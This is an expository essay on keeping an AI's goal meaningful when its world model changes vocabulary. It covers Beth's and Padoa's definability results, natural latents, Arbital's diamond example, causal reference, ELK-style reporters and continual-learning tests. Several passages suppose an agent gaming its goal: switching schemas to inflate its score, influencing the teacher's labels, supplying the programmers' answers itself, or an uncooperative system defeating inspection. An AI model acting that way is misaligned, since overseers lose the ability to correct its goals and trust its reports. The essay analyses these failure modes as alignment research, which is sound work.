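Take the learner that replaced `element` with `protons` and `neutrons`, and let carbon(a) stand for the old condition `element(a) = 6`. Suppose the learner still has one atom, r, from a sample that someone labeled as carbon, and that the bridge consists of three statements:

```
1. r is carbon.
2. Two atoms with different numbers of protons are never both carbon.
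3. Two atoms with the same number of protons are both carbon or both not.
```

None of these statements defines carbon. But if the new theory adds that r has six protons, then statement 3 implies that every atom with six protons is carbon, and statement 2 implies that no other atom is. The learner can therefore define carbon(a) as `protons(a) = 6`.

In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that first-order logic always provides such a definition. Let T be the new theory together with the bridge, and let P be an old predicate:

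```
If    any two states that satisfy T, contain the same objects
      and agree on every new symbol also agree on P,
then  T implies  "for all x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)"
      for some formula φ that contains only new symbols.
```

The proof in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) uses a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. By Craig's theorem, whenever one formula implies another, there is a third formula that the first implies, that implies the second, and that contains only symbols the two share. The proof applies this to T and a copy of T in which every old symbol is renamed, so that carbon becomes carbon′. Because the new symbols determine which atoms are carbon, T and its copy together imply that any carbon atom is also carbon′. T and the copy share only the new symbols, so Craig's theorem gives a formula φ in those symbols such that carbon(a)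 implies φ(a), and φ(a) implies carbon′(a). Since carbon′ obeys the same rules as carbon, φ(a) also implies carbon(a), so φ is the definition of carbon.

If every term in a goal has a definition of this kind, the agent can substitute the definitions and evaluate the goal in the new schema. But the formulas may be very long. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) points out that a definition can be too unwieldy for agents with limited abilities to grasp.

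### Showing that a bridge is too weak

In 1900, the mathematician Alessandro Padoa published a way to show that no definition exists, which is to find two states that match on the new symbols but differ on the old one. For example, suppose the bridge lacks statement 3 and a state has two atoms, r and an atom of carbon-14. The remaining statements allow both atoms to be carbon, but they also allow only r to be carbon. The numbers of protons and neutrons are the same in both cases, so no formula about protons and neutrons can define carbon. The programmer can therefore tell, without any experiments, that the bridge leaves open the choice between the broad and strict definitions.

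Ten Cate and Comer illustrate the method with height. Suppose Ann is taller than Bob, who is taller than Carol. If Bob and Carol swap places in the order, Ann is still the tallest, so a model that records only who is tallest can't define "taller than". A model that records who is taller than whom can define "tallest" as the person nobody is taller than. If a learner replaced "taller than" with "tallest", it could still express the goal of finding the tallest person, but not the goal of lining people up by height.

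Beth's theorem implies that whenever T doesn't define the old predicate, some pair of states proves this by Padoa's method. A weaker condition than Beth's is that every rearrangement of the objects that preserves the new symbols also preserves the old predicate. According to van Benthem, when this condition holds, T implies a finite list of possible definitions, at least one of which is right in each state. De Blanc's two identical rooms fail even this condition, because swapping them preserves everything in the new model but moves the goal to the other room.

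### Where the logical guarantee runs out

Beth's theorem compares states that contain the same objects, so it doesn't apply directly when a learner removes Atom and keeps only nuclei and electrons. Van Benthem describes an extension to pairs of vocabularies with different objects. It requires a map from new objects to old ones that reaches every old object, such as a map from each nucleus to its atom. It also requires a first-order theory of how the map works. If the new description then determines which atoms are carbon, some formula about nuclei is true of exactly the nuclei that belong to carbon atoms. The map is part of a bridge, so somebody still has to supply it.

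Another problem is that the theorem covers infinite states as well as finite ones, while an agent's states are finite lists of objects. Yuri Gurevich proved in 1984 that the theorem fails when only finite states are allowed, and Stolboushkin later derived this from a result about orderings. Craig's theorem, which the theorem's proof relies on, also fails in that case.

On finite chains of atoms, a bridge can determine an old predicate that no first-order formula in the new schema defines. Suppose the new schema has only the relation `before(a, b)`, and the bridge for the old predicate `even` requires that the first atom is not even and that exactly one of any two adjacent atoms is. In a finite chain, this makes the second, fourth and sixth atoms even, and so on. But no single first-order formula using only `before` defines these atoms in chains of every length. If one did, applying it to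 the last atom would express that the chain has an even number of atoms, which first-order logic can't do. This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem, which also covers infinite models. An infinite chain can contain atoms infinitely far from the first one, and among those the alternation can go either way, so the bridge doesn't determine `even` there.

This failure matters less for a program than for a formula, because a program can walk along the chain. More generally, if a state is finite and the bridge determines the old predicate, a program can try every assignment and keep the only one that satisfies the bridge. The goal therefore has a definite value, although 100 atoms have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰, so an agent would need a shortcut to find it.

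The guarantee also depends on the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, the theorem fails for second-order languages, which can make statements about all properties as well as all objects. It can also fail in weaker languages. *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property* (Andréka, 2014) proves this for languages limited to a fixed number of variables, when that number is at least three. *Preservation and definability for the fluted fragment* (2026) proves it for another restricted form of first-order logic, using a counterexample with only two objects. In both cases, the definition can be missing even when the old relation is certain to exist and be unique. Designers often restrict a learner's rule language to speed up search or reasoning, which may remove the formula that the goal needs.

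The theorem does not cover a bridge that holds only most of the time. Van Benthem raises the possibility of softer versions that would give definitions with exceptions, perhaps in a probabilistic sense, but leaves the question open.

### Concepts that separate observations reveal

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the problem from probability theory. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. These could also be one agent's old and new models. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be detailed descriptions of the molecules in two well-separated parts of a gas. Let Λ be a latent variable in one of the models. It may satisfy either or both of these conditions:

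```
Mediation:   P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]
Redundancy:  Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), with probability 1
```

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once an agent knows Λ, seeing X₁ doesn't help it predict X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

If the gas is in equilibrium, its temperature comes very close. Each part contains so many molecules that an agent can calculate the temperature accurately from either one. An agent that knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part from the positions and speeds of those in the other, because many collisions have scrambled the details.

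An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, has a simpler example. Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are visible in both pictures, and they are all that the pictures have in common.

The main theorem states that if an old latent is redundant and a new latent mediates between the same observations, the old latent is a function of the new one. To see why, suppose the old model has a concept "hot" that an agent can read from either part of the gas. Suppose also that, given the new latent, the gas has a 90% chance of being hot and a 10% chance of not being hot. By mediation, the two parts are independent given the new latent, so the answers read from them would disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. But redundancy requires them always to agree, so the new latent must determine whether the gas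 is hot.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If an old latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediating latent the new model uses, then it must also be redundant. The new model could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ accounts for anything it shares with X₂. The old latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Unless we know more about the new model, only natural latents have this guarantee.

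### Approximate natural latents

Exact redundancy is rare, so the approximate version is more useful:

```
H(old latent | new latent) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red
```

H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the old latent given the new one. The error ε_med is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the new latent is from mediating perfectly. The error ε_red is the most uncertainty that can remain about the old latent after seeing either observation alone.

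Wentworth and Lorell calculate these errors for a biased coin. Carol, who initially considers every bias equally likely, flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result (in effect, whether there were more heads or tails), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The old latent is the median of the first batch, and the new one is the bias. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The two batches nearly always have the same median, and knowing one median leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with one bit at the start.

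Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. If Carol flips the coin only twice, the results match two thirds of the time, so they are not independent. But all four combinations of results are possible, so there is no informative fact that can always be read from each flip on its own. Larger batches improve the approximation, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 die rolls into two groups of 500 instead of treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

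### Compression and redundancy

DreamCoder adds a function to its library when the function makes a collection of programs shorter, which depends on how often a fragment occurs in those programs. Library learning therefore doesn't select for redundancy, which depends on how many separate observations reveal a value in the world.

Suppose several of a learner's programs test whether the number of atoms in the left half of a gas sample is even. If the test occurs often enough to be worth storing, the learner adds it to the library. But the right half gives no information about the answer, so the redundancy error is a full bit, all the uncertainty there was, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a later model will contain the concept. A later model could describe the gas by its density and temperature and explain everything the halves have in common without containing the old concept. A goal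 of keeping that number even would then have no counterpart in the new model.

If only one program uses a gas's temperature, naming it saves no symbols, however many parts of the gas reveal it. Some library functions, such as `map`, don't correspond to anything that an observation could reveal.

For other functions, the answer depends on the sample. In a large, flawless diamond, a scan of one region is enough to infer that any atom deep inside another region has four carbon neighbors. Soot has an irregular arrangement, so a scan of one region gives little information about the neighbors of a particular atom elsewhere. `carbon_neighbours` saves the same number of symbols in both cases.

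Wentworth and Lorell suggest a connection with a different kind of compression. Any mediating latent determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the observations share. They expect, but don't prove, that systems will end up representing natural latents if they predict one observation from another and can pass only limited information between the two. That limit is on the size of a message about the data, while DreamCoder penalizes the length of its code, so its penalty doesn't create the same pressure. A designer who wants a goal term to last could instead estimate its redundancy error from data before writing the goal.

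### Models that disagree

The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but learners often change their schema because the old predictions failed. The models only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, so the designer can choose observations for which the revision doesn't change the predictions. For instance, the discovery of isotopes changes predictions about radioactive decay but has almost no effect on predictions about which bonds an atom forms. However, a designer can't know in advance which predictions will fail.

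The agent can avoid part of this problem if it has kept the rules f₁ and f₂ that read the old concept from the observations. The argument about hot gas uses only one set of probabilities, and the new model can supply all of them. Suppose two instruments independently record an atom's element. A model with protons and neutrons still predicts that the two records will nearly always match, and that their errors are unrelated once the nucleus is known. The numbers of protons and neutrons must therefore nearly determine the recorded element, even if the old model was badly wrong about decay. If both instruments record carbon-14 as element 6, the recovered concept is carbon in the broad definition.

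Without such a check, near agreement between the models does not guarantee that an old concept exists in the new one. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by the theory's developers, describes a channel that carries a million random bits. A trusting agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, and gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. A doubting agent reverses these probabilities. For the trusting agent, the million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent. For the doubting agent, an empty latent qualifies, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Yet their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits. A hundred observations, each twice as probable if the output is noise, would give the trusting agent the doubting agent's probabilities.

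One commenter doubted that this was a flaw, since a short but decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system such as the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Such an agent could go on evaluating its goal under the old hypothesis, but it would still have to translate the goal into the concepts of the new one.

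The post also proposes a partial fix, in which each agent builds its latent by resampling every variable given the others. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of variables grows.

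The choice of observations also matters more broadly. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that the pressures on AI systems to form similar concepts depend on scale and on the observer, so today's systems may be converging only on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world". Temperature gives some support to the point about scale. It is close to a natural latent for two large parts of a gas, but not for two molecules, because one molecule's speed is weak evidence of the temperature. A new model that explained only how pairs of molecules behave might therefore not contain temperature.

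A commenter on *The Plan*, a yearly post about Wentworth's research strategy, makes a related objection about human values. Concepts such as love and humor may depend on the architecture of human minds, and an AI system with a different architecture may have no use for them. Diamond is an easier case because many separate measurements can detect it.

### Finding the counterpart

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the new latent determines the old concept. The function that connects them may not be in the learner's library, or it may combine several entries. Similarly, the 2025 update of *The Plan* acknowledges that natural latents explain what information a model has to pass around but explain much less about how to represent it.

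An agent that has kept f₁ does not need to find the right library entry. It can take a state of the new model, simulate the reading X₁ that this state would produce, and apply f₁ to that reading. If the conditions hold exactly, f₁ gives the same answer for every reading simulated from the same latent. For the diamond goal, a programmer would have to save the rule that converts the scanner's readings into elements, and the new model would have to predict those readings.

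Any mistakes in the detectors carry over to the recovered concept. If both instruments recorded silicon as element 6, as the recalibrated scanner does, their records would still match, and the theorem would guarantee a counterpart for a concept that includes silicon.

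## Finding the goal's object again by description, by cause or by asking

Every revision needs its own bridge. Arbital suggests something more durable, a program that searches the agent's model for diamond and that the agent runs again whenever its representation changes:

```
after each schema change:
    D = find_diamond(current model)
    goal(s) = the amount of D in state s
```

In the original schema, `find_diamond` should return Atoms of element 6 with four neighbors of element 6. In the nuclear schema, it should return nuclei with six protons that share electrons with four others of the same kind. The goal no longer mentions Atom, so all its terms are still defined after Atom is removed.

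A goal like this gives the agent a reason to influence the search. If two schemas predict equally well but the search finds more "diamond" in one of them, the agent could raise its score by adopting that schema, without making any diamond. Arbital calls for an analysis showing that the agent has no such motive and that it treats the category's boundaries as a historical fact, not something its later decisions can affect. One way to remove the motive would be to judge every plan, including a plan to change the schema, by the D that the agent has already found.

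### Model languages that a program can search

`find_diamond` has to read any model the learner might write. No program could do this for AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs. In Arbital's example, one hypothesis predicts the sensor readings by simulating a universe, finding a superintelligent civilization that evolves there, and motivating it to predict the readings. To find diamond, the search would have to decode the simulated universe and then the superintelligence's thoughts, and it would work only if those thoughts included an estimate of how much diamond there is.

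Arbital proposes writing all hypotheses in a language whose parts a program can inspect. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, which consists of variables whose probabilities at each time step depend on the variables linked to them. Arbital suggests, without citing a proof, that these networks can represent any computer with limited memory. Because the links represent causes, a program can look up what caused a picture. Arbital calls this example unrealistic, and the hope is for a richer language of objects, causal relations and categories. Diamond might then be category #803,844 in a list that the program could search. Symbolic theories might also be suitable. Evans's doctoral thesis (2020) defines making sense of a sensory sequence as constructing a symbolic causal theory that explains it.

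For other systems, researchers would need tools that recover an ontology from internal representations. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, points out that we can only guess at a dog's ontology from its behavior, and may wonder whether it represents human beings at all. Looking inside an AI system could tell us more, but Del Rivo warns that the idea may be incoherent, that the engineering may be too hard, or that an uncooperative system may easily defeat it.

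A learned library provides part of what `find_diamond` needs. A program can list the functions, trace which ones call which, and run each on sample states. It could find `carbon_neighbours` by its behavior even if the learner had named it `f47`. But the library might also contain an interpreter for a second language. In 1960, John McCarthy published a short interpreter for Lisp written in Lisp. If a learner stored something similar, the rest of its world model could become data for the interpreter, and a search of the library's functions would find nothing about carbon. Arbital raises the same concern about Bayesian networks, which might represent the environment only by simulating some other program.

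The library's layers also differ from the multi-level maps that Arbital calls for. A function in DreamCoder's library expands completely into lower-level functions, whereas an agent planning to move a diamond ring needs to know that the ring is made of atoms without specifying them all. According to Arbital, even a theory of models with just two levels, the lower one only partly filled in, would be major progress.

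### By description

Arbital gives an example of a pattern that could identify carbon and diamond. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
W is carbon in a diamond if
    W consists of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, and
    W shares Xs with four other Ws, arranged in a tetrahedron
```

The programmer has electrons, protons and neutrons in mind for X, Y and Z, but the search doesn't need those names. It tries the types in the current model until it finds some that fit.

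The philosopher David Lewis described a general version of this method in his 1970 paper "How to Define Theoretical Terms". He takes the theory that introduces the terms, replaces each term with a variable, and defines the terms as names for whatever makes the result true:

```
Theory:      T(carbon, electron, proton, neutron)
Definition:  (carbon, electron, proton, neutron) =
             the only (W, X, Y, Z) for which T(W, X, Y, Z) is true
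```

The theory's other words must already have meanings. In Arbital's pattern, these include "near", "consists of" and "shares", so the search works only if each new schema has recognizable versions of those relations. Replacing them with variables too would make the pattern nearly empty. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if a description requires only that some relation with a certain structure exists, any collection with enough objects satisfies it.

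The pattern has more than one solution even in the intended schema. Y and Z are interchangeable, so protons could be the Ys and neutrons the Zs, or the reverse. On Lewis's 1970 account, terms with two solutions name nothing. This doesn't affect the goal, because W is the same in both solutions.

Other extra matches are more dangerous. If the agent adds a detailed description of a computer simulation to its model, the simulated carbon atoms may fit the pattern as well as real ones do. This can happen even when the agent only extends its model, which would have left the original goal unchanged. A designer could avoid the problem by running the search again only after a revision that affects the current match.

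The search can also find nothing. Each carbon atom inside a diamond has two inner electrons and shares another eight, in four pairs, with its neighbors. A program that identifies carbon by its six electrons, but includes all shared electrons in each atom's total, will count ten and find no carbon in the diamond.

Suppose the programmer fixes the electron count, and the learner then replaces protons and neutrons with quarks. A proton has two up quarks and one down quark, and a neutron has one up and two down. A carbon-12 nucleus therefore has 18 of each, which doesn't fit the pattern. A helium-4 nucleus, with two protons and two neutrons, has six of each, but helium has only two electrons and doesn't form bonds, so it doesn't match the whole pattern either.

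Lewis allowed a term to refer to something that nearly fits its theory, if it comes near enough. But someone has to decide how to measure nearness. Suppose the program adds up the errors in the numbers of electrons, up quarks, down quarks and bonded neighbors:

| | Electrons | Up quarks | Down quarks | Neighbors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Carbon-12 in diamond | 6 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 24 |
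| Helium-4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Helium is the better match by this measure, so the agent would collect it. A program that reported finding no exact match would be safer.

Even a perfect search would find only what matches the description. Arbital's pattern requires six Zs, so a search for it would find carbon only in the strict sense, which excludes carbon-13.

### By cause

Around the time of Lewis's paper, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names don't get their reference from descriptions. Suppose the only thing most people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man called Schmidt actually did the proof. "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, although Schmidt fits the description. On Kripke's account, that's because each speaker learned the name from another, in a chain that leads back to the naming of Gödel.

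Hilary Putnam gave a similar account of words for substances. In 1750, nobody knew that water was H₂O, but "water" already referred to whatever was the same liquid as the samples people had drunk and washed in. If a distant planet had a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition, the word as used on Earth wouldn't refer to it.

The corresponding goal is to make more of whatever caused certain pictures of diamonds. This definition doesn't mention atoms, so it could still apply after any change in the theory of atoms. The agent has to keep the pictures, and each new model has to include their causes.

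*Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI system a strawberry through a webcam. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean a nearby cause of the pixels, not the pixels themselves, and the system has to learn that meaning. A system that learned a concept of the pixels instead would have the same fault as the agent that wants pictures of diamonds.

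But a picture has many causes. Somebody mined a diamond, the diamond reflected light, the light struck a sensor, and the sensor produced the pixels. Philosophers use the term "qua problem" for the difficulty of saying which cause a word refers to, and as what kind of thing. Choosing the nearest cause would be wrong here, because it would pick out the state of the sensor instead of the diamond.

Labeled examples can rule out some of the candidates:

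| Example | Teacher's label | Diamond-like pixels | Diamond crystal | Gem from a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamond in front of the webcam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a diamond in front of the webcam | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mined diamond in a closed box | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic diamond in front of the webcam | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"Diamond crystal" and "things the teacher calls diamond" both match every label. An agent with the second goal could try to change what the teacher says. Telling the two apart would require examples that the teacher labels incorrectly and later corrects.

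The right link in the chain may also turn out to contain more than one kind of thing. One of Putnam's examples was jade, which consists of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Pointing at samples of both does not settle whether a third, similar mineral counts as jade.

Yudkowsky proposes a smaller version of the problem that he still considers difficult. The task is to build an algorithm that models the causes of its sensor readings and can learn concepts at any level of that model, including concepts about the readings themselves. The algorithm must be able to deceive its own sensors or create fake objects. It succeeds if it learns a goal about the real objects and pursues them even when it could fake them.

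### Simulators as the cause of the pictures

A more exotic objection, which Arbital credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies to agents that can reason about distant superintelligences. Such a superintelligence could run many simulations of agents that receive the same sensor readings as ours. If our agent can predict this, it may conclude that it is probably in one of the simulations. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures would then be whatever the simulators chose.

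The strength of this objection depends on how the agent reasons about copies of itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the existence of simulators who run a million copies. If it weights each possible world by the number of agents with its readings, the odds that it is simulated are:

```
(1/1,000) × 1,000,000 : 1  =  1,000 : 1
```

If it doesn't weight worlds this way, the probability that it is simulated can't exceed 1/1,000, because that is the probability that the simulators exist. Philosophers disagree about which method is correct.

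The causal account of reference doesn't help the designer here. Putnam argued in 1981 that if a brain had spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences, its word "tree" would not refer to real trees but might refer to features of the computer's program. By the same reasoning, a simulated agent that seeks the cause of its pictures is right to care about the simulator's data. The theory counts the goal's reference as correct, but the agent that runs on our hardware would reason this way too and neglect our diamonds.

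Adding a description could rule out causes without a crystal's structure, and according to Arbital, the two methods would probably work together. But a sufficiently detailed simulation might have that structure too. A more limited agent avoids the problem because it can't model distant superintelligences.

### By asking

When the search returns several candidates, the agent could assign each a probability and maximize expected value. Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead, especially if the candidates call for different plans. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "diamond" means real crystals and 10% sure that it means only simulated ones. If a simulated diamond needs a thousandth of the resources of a real one, the agent can make either one real diamond, with an expected value of 0.9, or 1,000 simulated ones, with an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The agent would simulate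 diamonds unless it asked, although it thinks this is probably not what the programmers want.

To ask a question, the agent has to find the programmers, so "programmer" becomes a goal term too. The designer could define a programmer's answer as whatever arrives through a particular keyboard or webcam, but the agent might then supply the answer itself, and answers through a replacement device wouldn't count. If the designer instead defines programmers as people in the agent's model, a new schema may split or remove the type Person. The agent would then need to ask what a person is before it could identify the programmers to ask.

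Arbital suggests finding the programmers by cause, as the agents that produced the AI's code. This is promising because code has fewer possible authors than a picture has causes. It becomes less reliable if the learner writes its own library, because the learner has then written much of its own code and could count itself among the programmers. The rule would have to refer to the code as it was before any learning.

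The commenter who attributed the whole difficulty to the diamond example also disputed this regress, arguing that the agent could relearn what a programmer is by repeating the original process. The commenter added that existing proposals for specifying goals indirectly don't pick out programmers in the agent's ontology, because they define behavior directly in terms of perceptions. The commenter later reported that Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently and to consider it serious.

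This answer stops the regress if the original process still works. But an agent that relies on rerunning that process is again storing a procedure instead of a definition, and the procedure can fail in the ways described above. For example, an agent that learned to recognize programmers by their voices would accept a recording.

The programmers could also inspect the new model themselves and identify what represents diamond in it. Arbital notes that they might have to repeat this after each change. If a learner changed its schema 1,000 times a day and each inspection took five minutes, they would need 83 hours of inspection a day. If only 1% of the changes affected a symbol that the goal depends on, and a program could identify those changes, inspecting them would take 50 minutes a day. Arbital says the approach could succeed if people can read the updates fast enough, or if most updates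 leave certain levels of the model intact or imply a defined relation between the old model and the new one. According to Arbital, this is most feasible for a system that carries out orders, uses known algorithms and doesn't improve itself.

### How far labeled examples can go

People can't answer questions about situations they don't understand, so a designer might hope to learn `find_diamond` from simpler cases. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on LessWrong, argues that no method can be guaranteed to do this safely. The post responds to an Alignment Research Center report about a vault that contains a diamond. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's sensors will show if an AI system carries out a plan. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether the diamond will still be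 in the vault.

People label a set of easy cases without error. These might be plans that move only one of the vault's mechanical parts. The method must then find a reporter that meets two conditions:

- **Safety:** it never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- **Generalization:** it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The post also assumes that the predictor computes something from which a simple function could obtain such answers. It then shows that even a small amount of generalization could be repeated:

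```
B0 = the easy cases whose answer is yes
B1 = B0 together with the cases where reporter 1 answers yes
B2 = B1 together with the cases where reporter 2 answers yes
...
```

No reporter gives a false yes, so each enlarged set is also free of false yeses and can supply labels for training the next reporter. If a suitable predictor always exists while there are cases left to add, the process has no reason to stop until it answers every case correctly. (The post doesn't prove that it would get there.)

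In some of those cases, people would have to adjust their concepts. The post describes a paragliding event where the organizers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the required license. The organizers could reasonably classify the visitor in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. To handle such cases safely, a reporter would need information about people's purposes, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. The post concludes that the original guarantee must have been impossible, but acknowledges that it has no formal proof of this.

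Several commenters thought the argument assumed too much. One said a suitable predictor is guaranteed to exist only if the easy cases, perhaps with the rest of the training setup, already contain all the information about the hard ones. Others pointed out that labels derived from earlier labels can't add information. One author agreed, explaining that the repeated process was meant to show that the guarantee had absurd consequences, but also thought the original labels might contain more information than they seem to. In that case, the repetition would only be a slow way to extract it.

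Another commenter proposed a shorter argument. If two possible worlds have the same labels for all the easy cases but different answers for case x, a reporter that must never give a false yes has to answer no to x in both. This resembles Padoa's method, with the labels in place of the new schema's symbols. The author objected that similar reasoning would make it impossible to learn the difference between cats and dogs from labeled photographs. The objection is weak because ordinary learning doesn't guarantee that it will avoid every false yes, a distinction the post makes in an appendix.

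Small errors would also accumulate. A commenter considered a vault with 20 switches, which can be set in 2²⁰ ways, half of them safe. If the process adds the safe settings one at a time and makes a mistake once in 1,024 additions, the probability of adding them all correctly is about 1 in 10²²². The author had suggested reducing errors by accepting a yes only if several reporters, trained on data from different kinds of sensors, agree. A commenter replied that the reporters might all make the same mistakes, since no two sets of sensor data are completely independent.

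The most practical reply was to let the reporter answer "ambiguous" when the question has no clear answer. The agent could then choose plans for which the answer is clearly yes. A similar suggestion was to detect cases unlike the training data. If every pilot in the data was either licensed and experienced or neither, a system could detect that the visitor was different and decline to judge. One commenter observed that the post was initially limited to cases with objective answers, so the later worry about ambiguous ones seemed to change the subject.

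The author answered with the example of a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its own mirror image. The dog's organs would look healthy, but its molecules would have the wrong handedness for digesting any food on Earth, and it would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Moving either the dog or the diamond across the room is also harmless. A reporter therefore has to distinguish the unfamiliar changes that matter from those that don't, and the author argued that this depends on what we value in dogs and diamonds.

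A model that represented chemistry accurately could predict that the dog would starve, so the reporter would have that fact. But the model would also predict countless harmless differences between the mirrored dog and the dogs in its training data. A reporter that gave no answer whenever anything was different would never answer in a new case. For diamond, fewer differences are relevant, and people could decide in advance how to treat many of them, such as whether isotopes matter.

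If the post is right, the process is impossible only when it is automated with a limited set of labeled examples. People could still analyze the new model, learn its physics, and decide for themselves what should count as diamond.

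## Tests of whether old goals still work after the vocabulary changes

Inspecting a new model after every change takes a lot of work. A cheaper check is to give the system its old tasks again and count how many it still completes. Research on continual learning, in which a system learns tasks one after another, has a standard measure for this called backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it as:

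```
backward transfer = average over earlier tasks i of
    (success on i after the last task) − (success on i just after learning i)
```

Negative backward transfer means that learning later tasks made the system worse at earlier ones, and a positive value means that it made the system better at them. In one experiment, a neural network learned to recognize handwritten digits at 20 different rotations, one rotation at a time. With five passes through each set of examples, its backward transfer was −0.40. Training a separate network for each rotation gave a value of zero, because later training did not change the earlier networks. A system that fails every task from the start also scores zero, so backward transfer is hard to interpret without the success rates.

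### How the Curator selects its vocabulary

*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) re-tests old tasks in a system that enlarges a symbolic vocabulary. The system's Curator uses a language model to write predicates and operators in PDDL, and keeps them in a library that carries over from one environment to the next. The Actor turns each plan into basic moves, such as turning or picking something up, and reports whether it reached the goal.

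In each cycle, the language model reads recent records of the agent's behavior and suggests new actions, new predicates or fixes to existing ones. A second call turns the suggestions into formal definitions, with Python code that tests each predicate on raw observations. The Curator then picks two sorts of goal to try. Positive probes are goals that the current model can't achieve but the candidate might make achievable. Regression probes are goals that the current model already supports. After the Actor has tried them, the Curator scores the candidate σ:

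```
score(σ) = q · (sum over blocked goals g of [ p(g | M with σ) − p(g | M) ]) − λ · c
```

M is the current model, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. The factor q estimates whether the candidate is valid, since its code may fail on real observations. The last term is the penalty for keeping the candidate, which Dai and colleagues set at 0.5 for every symbol.

If q is 0.9, a candidate that raises the success rate from 0 to 0.8 on each of two goals scores 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.94. A candidate that raises it from 0.4 to 0.9 on a single goal scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the Curator rejects it despite its 90% success rate. The Curator also requires at least three probes and a success rate of at least 70%. It kept the operator `navigate_to_object_to_grab` and discarded `pickup_object_at_position_4_2`, which was reliable but too narrow.

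Unlike DreamCoder, which stores functions because they shorten programs, the Curator stores symbols because they make new goals achievable. The sum covers only blocked goals, so breaking an old goal doesn't lower it, and only the separate regression probes protect old goals. Once the probe results stop improving, the Curator prunes its model by removing any element whose removal doesn't change them. Like other pruning rules, this one could delete a predicate that only a user's goal needs.

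It is unclear whether the system invents object types. Dai and colleagues list types among the things it can propose, and in one prompt they ask the language model for "new operators, predicates and types". But the output formats in the printed prompts have fields for actions, predicates and fixes, not types. The reported libraries contain five or six predicates and up to three operators per environment, with no count of types. The results are therefore evidence about new predicates and operators, and perhaps about redefined ones, since a fix can change what an existing symbol means.

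### Old tasks with the final library

The experiment used two families of grid world. In BabyAI, the agent trained on four environments, starting with walking to an object and ending with unlocking a door. In Zelda, it trained on three levels of a game with keys, doors and monsters. Dai and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on the earlier environments, using each environment's own reward function to define success. They ran everything with three random seeds.

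One comparison system, the Hoarder, used the Curator's proposals and reliability checks but kept every proposal that passed. The others were WorldCoder, PPO and Motif, which adds rewards based on a language model's preferences between recorded behaviors. Motif is a weak comparison because the language model didn't know the task, and its preferences were no better than chance. The table shows the average success rate on earlier environments for the Curator, the Hoarder, WorldCoder and PPO.

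| System | BabyAI | Zelda |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| WorldCoder | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Hoarder | 0.24 | 0.12 |

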